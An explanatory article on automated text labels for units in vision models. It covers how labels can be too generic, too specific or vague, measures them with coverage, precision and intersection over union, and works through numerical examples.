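# Overly generic and overly specific automated labels for neurons in vision models

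## How units in vision models get text labels

Automated neuron labelling is a technique in interpretability research, which studies how trained neural networks arrive at their outputs. A labelling tool attaches a word or short phrase, like "dog", "stripes" or "water OR river", to one small part of an image model, such as a single neuron. The label should describe the images that activate that part. Some labels are plainly false, while others are roughly right but too generic or too specific, as "animal" and "poodle" would be for a neuron that responds only to dogs. These errors are harder to spot than false labels because both words fit at least some of the images that activate the neuron.

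### Units and their activations

Researchers use "neuron" loosely, but labeling tools work on any part of a network that outputs a single number. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) calls such a part a *unit*, and the number it outputs is its *activation*. Three kinds of unit matter for vision models.

A convolutional network slides small filters across an image. Each filter produces a channel, which is the unit, and the channel's *activation map* is a grid of numbers showing how strongly the filter's pattern is present at each place. Channels at different depths respond to different things. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017) found mostly colour and texture detectors in the first two layers of one such network, and more detectors of parts, objects and scenes in the last two.

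A vision transformer cuts the image into square patches and represents each patch as a long vector, usually with one extra vector for the whole image. A unit here can be one coordinate of those vectors, so it has one activation per patch, or one per image if the tool reads only the extra vector. These units tend to be harder to label. Dreyer, Berend and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*, measured how much the images that most strongly activate a unit have in common, and found less in common for vision transformers than for ResNets, a standard family of convolutional networks. They attribute this to ResNets setting negative activations to zero, which ties a high activation to one definite pattern, while transformers often omit that step and can superimpose several signals in the same unit.

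The third kind of unit is not part of the original network at all. Single neurons often respond to unrelated things. Hernandez, Schwettmann and colleagues (2022), in *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features*, show one that fires for dog faces and for cupcakes. A *sparse autoencoder* is a second, small network that researchers train on the activations of the first in the hope of pulling such mixtures apart. In the version that Stevens, Chao and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models*, use, the encoder turns an activation vector $x$ into a much longer vector

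$$f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{enc}(x - b_{dec}) + b_{enc}),$$

where ReLU is the function that replaces negative values with zero, and a decoder rebuilds the original from it as $\hat{x} = W_{dec} f(x) + b_{dec}$. Training minimises the squared error between $x$ and $\hat{x}$ plus a penalty on the number and size of the non-zero entries in $f(x)$. Each entry of $f(x)$ is a *feature*, and each feature is a unit. Some of their autoencoders have 24,576 of them, of which only a few are active on any one patch.

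A sparse autoencoder's training objective doesn't refer to human concepts, so its features need not match any. Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, list the known kinds of mismatch. One concept can split across several features, so that "striped belly" becomes one feature for stripes and another for bellies. A general feature can also miss some cases that more specialised features pick up instead. This makes the general feature awkward to label, because an accurate description would have to include its exceptions ("dog, but not poodle"). It is also hard to tell how well a given autoencoder's features match human concepts. Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, compared the usual interpretability scores for vision autoencoders and found that they did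 not correlate with one another.

### From activations to a label

According to Oikarinen and colleagues, a label should approximate, in human-readable terms, the function from image to activation. A good label therefore covers both the inputs that activate the unit strongly and those that leave its activation low. Most tools follow roughly the same steps to find such a label.

Suppose a channel late in a convolutional network responds to wheels with spokes, but nobody knows this yet. The first step in labeling it is to choose a *probing dataset*, the images on which to record the channel's activations. In this example, the dataset is 10,000 street photographs. The network processes each photograph, and the labeling tool averages the channel's activation map into a single number.

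The tool then needs a rule for which of these 10,000 numbers count as high. It can set a *threshold*. With the threshold at the top 1%, the 100 photographs above it form the unit's *active set*. Or it can keep only the *top-activating images*, perhaps the strongest 15. Zhou and colleagues apply the threshold pixel by pixel. They enlarge each activation map towards the size of the image and set the threshold so that 0.5% of all map positions exceed it. Hernandez and colleagues keep 15 images per unit, with the active regions marked, and Dreyer and colleagues keep about 30, cropped to the part that matters for the unit.

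The labeling method then scores a set of candidate labels. Suppose the candidates are "vehicle", "spoked wheel" and "bicycle", and they fit the photographs as follows.

| Candidate | Fits, of the 100 active photographs | Fits, of the 9,900 others |
| --- | --- | --- |
| vehicle | 98 | 1,900 |
| spoked wheel | 96 | 14 |
| bicycle | 70 | 5 |

The tool keeps the candidate with the best score, so the label depends on what the score measures. If it measures only how many active photographs a label fits, "vehicle" ranks first. If it measures the share of a label's photographs that activate the unit, "bicycle" ranks first with 70 of 75, ahead of "spoked wheel" with 96 of 110. "Spoked wheel" ranks first only if the score combines both measures. If a tool instead works from the top 15 images, and all 15 happen to show bicycles, it has no evidence that the unit also fires for motorcycles and carts.

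A unit's label depends as much on the probing dataset as on the score. Stevens and colleagues found an autoencoder feature that fires on images of Rio de Janeiro, the Brazilian flag and the patterned pavement of Copacabana, but not on Machu Picchu or the flag of Argentina. They then looked for its counterpart in DINOv2, a vision transformer trained on images without text, and found a feature that also fired on Brazilian pictures. But in ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, the images that activated this feature most were of lamps. Someone who probed it only with Brazilian pictures would have labelled it "Brazil".

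### Where candidate labels come from

*Contrastive Semantic Projection* (Bouanani, Berend and colleagues, 2026) points out that proposing candidate labels and choosing among them are separate tasks. A tool can do one well and the other badly, and scoring can only select a label that has been proposed. The set of candidates, or *candidate vocabulary*, comes from one of four sources.

The oldest source of labels is a fixed list of annotated concepts. Network Dissection, the method of Zhou and colleagues, takes its labels from Broden, a collection of images in which people have marked 1,197 concepts, most of them down to the pixel. These annotations let researchers check exactly where a concept and a unit's activation overlap. Some decisions about how broad a label can be are made before any unit is labeled. For example, Broden's makers removed 29 synonyms that they considered overly general,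 such as "machine" for a car. A unit that detects something missing from the list gets the nearest concept on it, or no label.

Logical formulas extend what such a list can describe. *Compositional Explanations of Neurons* (Mu and Andreas, 2020) joins annotated concepts with AND, OR and NOT, and describes one unit as "(water OR river) AND NOT blue". For another unit, the best single label on the list was "bullring", which was far too narrow. Its formula includes pitches, tennis courts, baseball fields and several more concepts, so the unit seems to detect sports fields in general, for which the list had no single word.

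Other tools write labels in free text instead of choosing them from a list. MILAN, by Hernandez and colleagues, is a captioning model trained on human descriptions of some 20,000 units, and it writes a new phrase for each unit's top-activating images. More recent tools use general-purpose language models. In LINE, by Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues (2026), a language model proposes a concept, an image generator generates images of it, and the unit's response to those images guides the next proposal. One unit's label changed from "pool table" to "weightlifting" in this way. Free text can express more than a list, but the labels reflect the tendencies of the model that writes them. When Bouanani and colleagues moved to photographs of skin lesions, the models that had worked for everyday images tended to give generic, non-medical phrases, so they switched to a stronger one.

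The fourth source is an ordinary word list combined with an encoder such as CLIP. CLIP has an image encoder and a text encoder, trained together on captioned pictures so that a picture and its own caption get similar vectors and mismatched pairs do not. The similarity between a word's vector and a picture's vector therefore roughly measures how well the word fits the picture, without human annotation. *CLIP-Dissect* (Oikarinen and Weng, 2022) takes the 20,000 most common English words, computes how well each one fits each probing image, and labels the unit with the word whose fit across the images best matches the unit's activations. Dreyer and colleagues instead average the CLIP vectors of a unit's top-activating images and look for the text closest to that average.

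The choice of vocabulary affects how accurate the labels are, which can be measured on units whose correct labels are known. Each unit in the last layer of an image classifier stands for one class, so its correct label is the class name. Oikarinen and Weng labelled these units in a ResNet with the same method and images, changing only the vocabulary, and measured how similar the labels were to the class names on a scale where 1 means identical. The average similarity was 0.42 with Broden's concepts, 0.53 with the 20,000 common words, and 0.97 with the class names themselves as candidates. Most of the shortfall therefore came from words missing from the vocabulary. Hidden units have no class name to check against, but the gap probably exists there too. Zaigrajew and colleagues report that about a quarter of the concepts LINE found were absent from predefined vocabularies.

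Researchers disagree about whether MILAN's labels are too generic or too specific. Oikarinen and Weng compared the labels with the five images that most strongly activated each unit and found many of the labels too generic. Zaigrajew and colleagues say that MILAN struggles with broad concepts and produces descriptions that are too narrow. Both groups may be right, about different units or by different measures.

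### What people use the labels for

Labels can be used to audit a model, which means checking it for things it should not have learned. Hernandez and colleagues audited image classifiers whose makers had blurred all faces in the training photographs to protect privacy. They searched the units' labels for words such as "face", "nose" and "eyes". Models trained on ordinary photographs had 213 units selective for human faces, and the matching models trained on blurred photographs still had 142. Several of these 142 seemed to respond more strongly to female or Asian faces.

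An audit of this kind depends on how broad the labels are. MILAN once described a unit for sea life as "similar color patterns", and a search for face units would never find one with a label that vague. The label "face" would let the search find the unit but would leave out its preference for one group. The label "Asian faces" could mislead, because the units responded to these groups preferentially, not exclusively, and a reader who took it literally would think the unit didn't respond to any other faces.

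A second use of labels is to find spurious cues, features that accompany a class in the training data without belonging to it. Dreyer and colleagues examined how a ResNet recognises an ox and found that it relied partly on units for palm trees, carts and Indian people, because many of its training pictures show farmers working with oxen. They then generated pictures containing these cues. With one cue at a time, the model could still distinguish the pictures from real oxen almost perfectly. With all three together, "ox" was among its five most likely answers more than half the time. The labels determine which cues such a test includes. If the palm-tree unit had been labelled "outdoor scene", it would have looked harmless and nobody would have included palm trees in the test. If a unit for all kinds of tropical plants is labelled "palm tree", the test covers only part of the cue and understates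 the model's dependence on it.

The third use, editing, depends most on the label because someone acts on it. Hernandez and colleagues trained a classifier on pictures that often had the class name printed in a corner, then tested it on pictures with random names printed there. Accuracy was 58.8%, compared with 69.9% on pictures without the misleading text. They used their labels to find 300 units related to text, and deleting 13 of them raised accuracy by 4.9 percentage points. When labels are too generic, the list of units to delete includes some that are also useful, and when they are too specific, it misses some that cause the errors.

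Editing can also succeed without a good label. In *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail*, Vitry, Edgeworth and colleagues (2026) ranked directions inside a frozen model by their likely role in its errors, without using annotations of the bias. They tested the method on Waterbirds, a dataset in which the background misleads the model about the bird. Suppressing the top-ranked directions raised accuracy on the group of images the model classified least accurately by up to 17.9 points. On photographs of celebrities, the harmful directions overlapped only partly with the annotated attribute, gender, so the label "gender" would have been an imperfect guide to which units to edit.

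A sensible label does not guarantee a successful edit. In a network that detects skin cancer, Dreyer and colleagues removed 40 of the 512 units in the second-to-last layer because their labels referred to rulers, plasters or reddened skin. Accuracy on clean images improved slightly, but accuracy on harmless lesions still fell by more than 20% when they were tinted red. Only retraining made the network much less sensitive to the tint. The researchers may have missed some of the responsible units because the labels were too narrow. Equally, the redness signal may have been spread across units that mainly respond to other features, in which case better labels would not have helped.

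## What makes a label too generic or too specific

To judge whether "palm tree" is too narrow a label for a unit, one has to compare the set of images that activate the unit with the set of images that show palm trees. Being too generic and being too specific are two ways a label can fail to make these sets match.

### Both errors as relations between sets

Let $A$ be the unit's active set, and let $L$ be the images in the probing dataset that the label describes. Oikarinen and colleagues call a label too generic if $L$ is a proper superset of $A$, as with "animals" for a unit that activates only on dogs. They call a label too specific if $L$ is a proper subset of $A$, as with "black cat" for a unit that activates on all cats. For a perfect label, $L = A$.

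Real labels rarely meet these conditions exactly. In the earlier example of street photographs, "vehicle" fits 98 of the 100 active photographs. Because it misses two, $L$ is not strictly a superset of $A$, although the label is plainly too generic. Two ratios turn the errors into matters of degree:

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{|A \cap L|}{|A|}, \qquad \text{precision} = \frac{|A \cap L|}{|L|}.$$

Here $|A \cap L|$ is the number of images that both activate the unit and fit the label. A label is too specific to the degree that its coverage falls below 1, because it misses images that activate the unit. As precision falls below 1, the label fits more images that don't activate the unit and becomes too generic. "Vehicle" has a coverage of 0.98 and a precision of 98/1,998, or about 0.05. "Bicycle" has a coverage of 0.70 and a precision of 0.93.

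A label can be both too generic and too specific, and this may be the usual case. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) applied the same ratios to a language model, where the inputs are pieces of text. They read a label as the claim that a neuron activates on all and only the inputs the label describes. For the label "years between 2000 and 2003", this claim is false if the neuron doesn't activate on "2001" or if it activates on "pizza". They tested 300 labels that GPT-4 had written for neurons in GPT-2 XL, an older language model, all rated highly by GPT-4's own scoring. Even these labels missed half of the inputs that activated the neuron (coverage 0.50), and about a third of the inputs they described didn't activate it (precision 0.64).

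The definitions compare sets of images, not the meanings of words. Oikarinen and colleagues' tests of scoring rules also work on sets of images, making a correct label artificially broader or narrower by adding or removing images at random. To check that the results hold for terms people actually use, they repeated the tests with real broader and narrower terms from WordNet, a dictionary that arranges words in a hierarchy, and the same scoring rules passed.

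### A unit for pets

Oikarinen and colleagues illustrate the ratios with a probing dataset of six images: a dog, a cat, another dog, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. An imaginary unit activates only on pets, so its active set is the first three images. The table also includes intersection over union (IoU), which divides the number of images in both sets by the number in either, $|A \cap L| / |A \cup L|$.

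| Label | Images it fits | Active images among them | Coverage | Precision | IoU |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| dog | 2 | 2 | 2/3 = 0.67 | 2/2 = 1 | 2/3 = 0.67 |
| cat | 1 | 1 | 1/3 = 0.33 | 1/1 = 1 | 1/3 = 0.33 |
| pet | 3 | 3 | 3/3 = 1 | 3/3 = 1 | 3/3 = 1 |
| animal | 6 | 3 | 3/3 = 1 | 3/6 = 0.5 | 3/6 = 0.5 |

For a neuron that fires on all pets and nothing else, "pet" and "animal" both get perfect coverage, so a tool that relies on coverage may choose the broader label. Precision doesn't rule out the narrower labels, since it is perfect for "dog", "cat" and "pet" alike. Of these labels, only "pet" gets the top IoU score.

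IoU also ranks "dog" above "animal", but this order depends on the probing dataset. Without the monkey and the flamingo, "animal" would fit four images, three of them active, and its IoU would rise to 0.75, above the 0.67 for "dog". A label looks more generic when the dataset contains more inactive images that fit it.

### Two meanings of "precision"

Precision is the share of positive predictions that are correct, and recall is the share of actual positives that are predicted. Applying these terms to a unit and its label requires choosing which of the two is the predictor. If the label predicts when the unit activates, recall is the share of images activating the unit that the label fits, and precision is the share of images fitting the label that activate the unit. If the unit is instead treated as a detector for the concept in the label, the two definitions are swapped. Oikarinen and colleagues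 regard the choice as arbitrary and use the label as the predictor, as Huang and colleagues do.

*Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs* (2014) asked crowd workers to name the common theme in the images that most strongly activated a unit, and to mark the images that fit it. The paper defines the unit's "precision" as the percentage of these images that fit, and for one analysis it keeps only units above 75%. This figure measures how many of the strongest images the label covers, so a label as generic as "object" could score 100%. Under the opposite convention, where precision is the share of images fitting the label that activate the unit, a high score would indicate that the label is not too generic.

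*Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* (2023) adds more names, including the especially misleading "samples coverage", which is a form of precision. It is the fraction of label-matching images on which the unit is active.

| Meaning | Name used below | Names in other works |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Share of the active set that the label describes | coverage | recall (Oikarinen and colleagues, Huang and colleagues); precision (*Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*); activation coverage (*Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*) |
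| Share of what the label describes that activates the unit | precision | precision (Oikarinen and colleagues, Huang and colleagues); detection accuracy, samples coverage (*Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*) |

### Half-right and misplaced labels

The words "generic" and "specific" don't obviously describe some labeling errors. Suppose the unit from the previous section that responds to dog faces and to cupcakes is labeled "dog faces". Oikarinen and colleagues count this label as too specific, because they treat such a unit's activations as an OR of separate concepts and the label describes only one of them. They are right that the label covers only part of what the unit responds to, but calling it too specific can suggest replacing it with a broader word. The label should instead include the second concept, because any ordinary word that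 covers both dog faces and cupcakes, such as "object", also covers nearly everything else.

Some current tools allow a label to name several concepts. *AnyBottle* (2026) prompts the model to list all the concepts, separated by "OR", if a unit is selective for more than one. But the model starts from a summary of the unit's top four images. If a unit responds to both dogs and cupcakes but all four images show dogs, only the model's follow-up experiments can reveal the cupcakes.

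A model's label can also omit a second concept that is present in its input. Chiaburu and colleagues gave a language model captions of image patches, along with an autoencoder feature's activation for each patch on a scale from 0 to 10. A patch of cloudy sky and a curled leaf both scored 6, and a grassy field scored 5. The model's label described green vegetation and did not mention the sky.

The label "bird" is too generic for a unit that activates only for flying birds. Its coverage is perfect because all flying birds are birds, but every perched bird that leaves the unit inactive lowers its precision. If every bird in the probing dataset is flying, however, "bird" and "flying bird" describe the same images, and no score computed on that dataset can distinguish them.

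Bouanani and colleagues describe a harder case, a unit for spider webs that several tools label "spider" because most pictures of webs include a spider. Oikarinen and colleagues class this kind of error as "too generic", meaning that the top-activating images all share a concept but other images with that concept don't activate the unit. This unit also responds strongly to an empty web, so the definition doesn't fit, because the images that activate the unit and the images of spiders overlap without either set containing the other.

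Suppose 100 photographs activate the unit, all of them show webs, and 80 of these include a spider. Another 120 photographs show spiders without webs. "Spider" then has a coverage of 80/100, or 0.8, and a precision of 80/200, or 0.4. A broader word such as "arachnid" would lower precision further, and a narrower one such as "garden spider" would lower coverage. The label needs to name a different object, in this case the web.

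One method labeled another of their units "resort area", a second labeled it "palm" and a third labeled it "thatch palm". Bouanani and colleagues consider "thatch palm" the most accurate. If they are right, "palm" is correct but too broad, while "resort area" names a place where such palms often grow.

People may not reliably notice the difference between a generalisation and a mistake. In *When concept-based XAI is imprecise*, Müller (2025) asked 33 people to rate a simulated AI that judged whether railway scenes were dangerous. The AI explained each decision with snippets from other pictures. Some explanations generalised over the action, with snippets that showed people in the same position relative to the tracks but doing various things. In others, every snippet showed the same wrong action. Participants rated the AI about equally in both cases, and lower than when the snippets matched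 the scene exactly. They reacted strongly when the snippets got the position relative to the tracks wrong. The explanations were pictures, not words, so the result applies only loosely to labels, but it gives some reason to doubt that overall ratings would distinguish a generic label, such as "bird" for flying birds, from a wrong one, such as "spider" for webs.

### General labels and vague labels

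"Animal" is a general label, so its $L$ is large, but people will agree on whether nearly every photograph shows an animal. "Texture" is vague because every photograph has some texture, and nobody can say which ones the label excludes. "Similar color patterns", the label that MILAN gave to its sea-life unit, is also vague because it omits what the patterns are similar to. The $L$ of a vague label has no settled boundary, so two people who draw the boundary differently will compute different values of coverage and precision for the same label and unit.

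A label can be vague without being general. "Slightly reddened skin" fits few photographs in an ordinary dataset, but it is hard to say exactly which ones. Replacing a vague label with a narrower one therefore may not make it clearer.

Disagreement between raters is a rough measure of how vague a label is. The framework of Oikarinen and colleagues can record, for each image, the fraction of raters who see the concept in it. To compute coverage and precision, they round this fraction, so a concept counts as present if at least half of the raters see it. An image in which five of nine raters see "texture" then counts the same as one in which all nine do, so these scores do not reflect the disagreement.

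*VIGOR* (2026), a benchmark for visual reasoning in multimodal models, offers some evidence on which visual concepts people find hard to judge. Three reviewers checked whether its automatic annotations were correct. The agreement rate was 0.801 for objects, 0.735 for scenes and 0.685 for "primitive" concepts such as colours and edges. Colours are not necessarily more general than objects, so breadth alone doesn't explain the gap. However, the reviewers judged marked regions of images rather than labels for units, and some of the low agreement may come from badly drawn regions.

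Huang and colleagues found that vague wording was common in labels for language-model neurons. More than 30% of the labels they studied contain the phrase "related to", as in "pizza and related food items", which could mean pizza toppings, all Italian food or both. Other labels give a general concept followed by a special case, such as "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods". A reader could take this to mean either periods only or all sentence-ending punctuation, so it is hard to show that the label is too broad or too narrow, whether or not the neuron responds to question marks. Huang and colleagues left ambiguous sentences out of their tests, so their precision and coverage figures describe only the clearer cases.

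Labels for vision units show the same pattern. The vegetation label that Chiaburu and colleagues report also describes the feature as "specifically focusing on" textures, veins and shapes. They note that most of the common terms in their automated labels are rather generic.

The instructions given to labelling models may be part of the cause. A prompt in *Interpreting Neurons in Deep Vision Networks with Language Models* (2024) includes instructions not to be vague, but also to summarise "most, not necessarily all" of what a set of image descriptions have in common, so a label need not fit every description. The researchers' worked examples are also loose. One gives the label "multicolored textiles" to five captions, including one that describes a white windmill with a red door. Another uses "red-themed scenes", which doesn't specify how much red a scene needs.

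Huang and colleagues suggest writing labels in a formal language, such as a programming language, instead of English. Mu and Andreas's logical labels are partly formal, because AND, OR and NOT have fixed meanings. But the concepts these operators join can still be vague. For example, there is no sharp boundary between "blue" and "green".

### Describing one unit and telling units apart

Coverage and precision measure how well a label fits its own unit. A researcher searching thousands of labels also needs them to distinguish one unit from another. If 40 units in a layer all have the label "dog", the researcher can't tell them apart by label, even if each label is roughly right.

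If two units have different active sets, the same label can't be perfect for both, so when two such units share a label, at least one of them could have a better one. Distinct labels aren't necessarily accurate, though, because a tool could give every unit a different label and be wrong each time.

Bouanani and colleagues measured both the variety of labels and their fit to the images. They had language models propose three labels for each of 200 units, first from only the images that activate the unit most, and then with contrastive images added, which look similar but barely activate it. Adding the contrastive images raised the number of different labels among the 600 from 390 to 529. The labels' similarity to the activating images, as measured by CLIP, rose by only 1.0%, and their similarity to the contrastive images fell by 0.6%. These percentages are not on the same scale as the count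 of labels, but they show why greater variety can't be used as a measure of better fit.

Even a perfect description of each unit's active set would miss some differences between units. Huang and colleagues point out that "numerical values" might describe both a neuron that detects a number and one that helps to compare two numbers. A label would have to include the neuron's effect on the model's output to distinguish them. Oikarinen and colleagues treat descriptions of that effect as a separate kind of explanation, and think that an ideal account of a unit would cover both what activates it and how it affects the output, possibly with different labels.

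### Units without a single correct label

Calling a label too broad or too narrow seems to assume that some other label is exactly right, but many units may have no such label. MILAN's evaluation compared its labels with descriptions that people had written for the same units. Oikarinen and colleagues consider this comparison unreliable because it assumes that each unit has one correct description in words and that somebody can find it. They doubt this for units that respond to unrelated things or to particular graphical patterns with no name.

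In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) argue that people will need new words for machines' concepts because these differ from human ones. They say a good new word should be general enough to reuse in many contexts but specific enough to convey precise information, so invented labels can also be too generic or too specific. They demonstrate the idea with words that control the length and variety of a language model's answers, but don't test whether invented words would help with units in vision models.

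People describe the same unit in different ways. Chiaburu and colleagues showed participants photographs of birds, marked with the activations of two autoencoder features. For one feature, some participants wrote "tree branches", some mentioned bark and texture, and one thought of the bird's habitat or size. For the other, answers ranged from the water's surface to its ripples and its colour. These answers came from 16 of the 21 participants. The researchers excluded the rest because their answers were missing or as unspecific as "an object part", so the full range was wider.

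These descriptions varied in quality. After writing them, each participant predicted the features' activations on new photographs. The average correlation with the true activations was 0.51 for the branch feature and 0.63 for the water feature, with large differences between people. A language model that wrote its own descriptions and made its own predictions reached 0.66 and 0.88. The scores depend on skill at predicting as well as the quality of the description, but they make it possible to compare descriptions without first deciding which is correct.

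The objection does not affect coverage or precision, because both formulas refer only to the images that activate the unit and the images that the label describes, not to a correct label. If English had no word for pets, "dog" would still miss the cat, "animal" would still include the bear, the monkey and the flamingo, and both errors would be the same size. Vagueness is a more serious problem, because neither measure can be computed without an agreed $L$.

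If no label is exact, the better choice depends on what someone wants to infer from it. Concluding that a unit labeled "dog" does not respond to faces requires high coverage, meaning that nearly everything that activates the unit is a dog. Predicting that a new picture of a dog will activate the unit requires high precision.

Sometimes several labels are equally good. In a collection of bird photographs, "branches" and "places where birds perch" may describe almost the same images and so have almost the same coverage and precision. Adding photographs of trees without birds to the probing dataset might help distinguish the two labels, but until then there is no basis for calling either one the correct label.

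## How intersection over union treats broad and narrow labels

A broader label usually has higher coverage and lower precision, so a tool that must choose one label needs a rule for weighing coverage against precision. *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) used intersection over union (IoU) as that rule, and many later tools do the same. Because IoU is a simple ratio, basic algebra shows when a broader label scores higher than a narrower one.

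### Network Dissection step by step

The method takes its labels from Broden, a collection of annotated images that Bau and colleagues made by merging five existing ones. It contains 60,000 images, according to *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs* (2020). The concepts fall into six categories: scenes, objects, parts, materials, textures and colours. Scene and texture labels apply to whole images. Every pixel has one of eleven colour names, and a pixel can have several labels at once, such as "cat", "leg" and "black".

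For each unit, the procedure has three steps:

1. Mark the active pixels, which are those where the unit's enlarged activation map reaches the top-0.5% threshold described earlier.
2. For each concept, calculate the IoU between the active pixels and the pixels annotated with the concept.
3. Label the unit with the highest-scoring concept, and count it as a detector for that concept if the IoU exceeds 0.04.

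If $M_k(x)$ is the set of active pixels of unit $k$ in image $x$, and $L_c(x)$ is the set of pixels annotated with concept $c$, the score is

$$\text{IoU}_{k,c} = \frac{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cap L_c(x)|}{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cup L_c(x)|}.$$

The intersection and the union are each summed over all images before dividing, so there is one score for the whole dataset. A picture filled by a dog therefore affects the score for "dog" more than a picture with a small dog in the distance.

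Bau and colleagues compute these sums for each concept using only images with at least one label from the concept's category. A picture from the texture collection has no object annotations, so it would be wrong to treat it as a picture without dogs. However, this means that a unit's score for a texture and its score for an object come from different images, and step 3 compares the two scores directly.

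Intersection over union (IoU) can favour a label that is too specific when it is computed on only some of the images. Human annotators described one unit as a window detector, while Network Dissection labelled it "chequered", which is a texture. Suppose a unit like this has 5,000 active pixels, with 1,000 in texture images and 4,000 on windows in street photographs. If "chequered" fits 2,000 pixels in the texture images, and 500 of those are active, the IoU on the texture images alone is 500/2,500, or 0.20. Over all the images it would be 500/6,500, or 0.08, because the 4,000 window pixels would count as misses.

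### The size of a label limits its score

A label and an active set can't share more pixels than the smaller of them contains, and together they cover at least as many pixels as the larger. IoU therefore has an upper limit that depends only on their sizes:

$$\text{IoU} \le \frac{\min(|A|, |L|)}{\max(|A|, |L|)}.$$

In Network Dissection, the active set is about 0.5% of all pixels. To score above the 0.04 threshold, a concept must cover more than 0.04 × 0.5% = 0.02% of the pixels and less than 0.5% / 0.04 = 12.5%. A smaller concept fails even if all its pixels activate the unit, and a larger one fails even if it includes the entire active set. The eleven colours cover every pixel, so they average 9.1% each, and a colour of that size can score at most 0.055.

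These limits are approximate because enlarging the maps slightly changes the active share, and the share can also differ between categories, which have different images. For example, a unit that is active on 2% of the pixels in texture images has a range of 0.08% to 50% for textures. *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) later marked the top 1% of activations as active but kept the threshold of 0.04, which doubles both ends of the original range.

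To see how the limit affects the choice of label, suppose a dataset has 1,000,000 pixels, a unit is active on 5,000 of them, and three labels are available.

| Label | Pixels it fits | Active pixels among them | Coverage | Precision | Highest possible IoU | Actual IoU |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| tennis court | 2,000 | 350 | 0.07 | 0.175 | 0.40 | 0.053 |
| sports ground | 20,000 | 2,000 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.087 |
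| outdoors | 400,000 | 4,800 | 0.96 | 0.012 | 0.0125 | 0.012 |

"Outdoors" misses only 200 of the active pixels and scores close to its maximum, but that maximum is far too low to win. Size alone doesn't explain why "tennis court" loses to "sports ground". "Tennis court" has the best precision and the highest maximum score, while the unit is inactive on nine-tenths of the pixels that "sports ground" describes.

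### When a broader label scores higher

Let $I$ be the number of pixels in both the label and the active set, and $U$ the number in at least one of them, so that IoU is $I/U$. Broadening the label adds a region with $t$ active pixels (hits) and $f$ inactive ones (false alarms). The hits increase $I$ but not $U$, because every active pixel is already in the union. The false alarms increase only $U$. The new score is $(I+t)/(U+f)$, and

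$$\frac{I+t}{U+f} > \frac{I}{U} \quad \text{exactly when} \quad \frac{t}{f} > \frac{I}{U}.$$

So broadening raises the score whenever the ratio of hits to false alarms in the added region exceeds the current IoU. In terms of the hit rate, the share of the added pixels that are active, the condition is

$$\frac{t}{t+f} > \frac{\text{IoU}}{1+\text{IoU}}.$$

At an IoU of 0.05, a hit rate above 4.8% is enough. The requirement rises to 20% at an IoU of 0.25 and 33% at 0.50, and it never exceeds 50%.

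Every tennis court is a sports ground, so broadening the label from "tennis court" to "sports ground" only adds pixels. Of the 18,000 added, 1,650 (9.2%) are active, which is more than the 5.0% needed to raise the score. The score therefore rises, even though precision falls from 0.175 to 0.10. Broadening the label again to "outdoors" adds 380,000 pixels, of which only 0.7% are active. Raising the score now requires 8.0%, so it falls sharply.

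Conversely, removing part of a label raises IoU only if the hit rate in that part is below the same required level. Suppose "sports ground" includes golf courses, and the unit is active on 9% of their pixels. Excluding them would raise the label's precision, because 9% is below its average of 10%, but lower the IoU, because 9% is above the required 8.0%.

Low IoU scores are normal for hidden units. In *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment*, La Rosa and Gilpin (2025) label 512 units in a scene classifier with formulas of up to three human-annotated concepts. For the highest of five activation ranges, the average IoU was 0.070, with a coverage of 0.18 and a precision of 0.14. The IoU of a label with that score rises when the label is broadened to include a region in which more than 6.5% of the pixels are active. The best-scoring label for a typical unit may therefore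 include many regions that hardly activate it.

Replacing IoU with the F1-score, the harmonic mean of precision and coverage, would not change the ranking of labels. Oikarinen and colleagues show that F1 equals $2\,\text{IoU}/(1+\text{IoU})$, which rises whenever IoU rises. Adding a region to a label raises both scores only if the region's hit rate is more than half the current F1-score.

### Random additions and omissions

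To raise IoU, even a loosely broadened label has to add pixels that activate the unit more often than most pixels do. In an appendix, Oikarinen and colleagues work out what happens when a label grows at random. Let $b$ be the number of active pixels outside the label and $d$ the number of inactive pixels outside it. Pixels drawn at random from outside the label are active and inactive in the ratio $b/d$, so adding them raises IoU only if $b/d$ exceeds the current IoU.

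For "tennis court", $b/d$ is 4,650/993,350, or 0.005, less than a tenth of its IoU. At a cut of 0.5%, the ratio can't exceed about 0.005 for any label that fits the active pixels better than chance. Random padding therefore lowers the score of every label that passes the 0.04 threshold.

Adding pixels to a label at random can raise its score if the unit is active much more often. Suppose a unit is active on 500,000 of the million pixels, and a label fits 100,000 pixels, 80,000 of them active. The IoU is 0.15, but the ratio of active to inactive pixels outside the label, $b/d$, is 420,000/480,000, or 0.88. Because this ratio is higher than the IoU, adding pixels at random would improve the score.

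Random omissions always lower IoU because they remove hits and false alarms at the same rate while the active set stays the same size. The drop in IoU from random omissions or additions depends on the label's size relative to the active set, as the invented example shows.

| Label | Original IoU | IoU after randomly halving the label | IoU after randomly doubling it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| tennis court (2,000 pixels) | 0.053 | 0.030 | 0.042 |
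| sports ground (20,000 pixels) | 0.087 | 0.071 | 0.048 |

The active set has 5,000 pixels. "Tennis court" covers fewer pixels than that and loses more IoU from shrinking, while "sports ground" covers more and loses more from growing. IoU thus favours labels that are about as large as the active set, as well as those in the right place.

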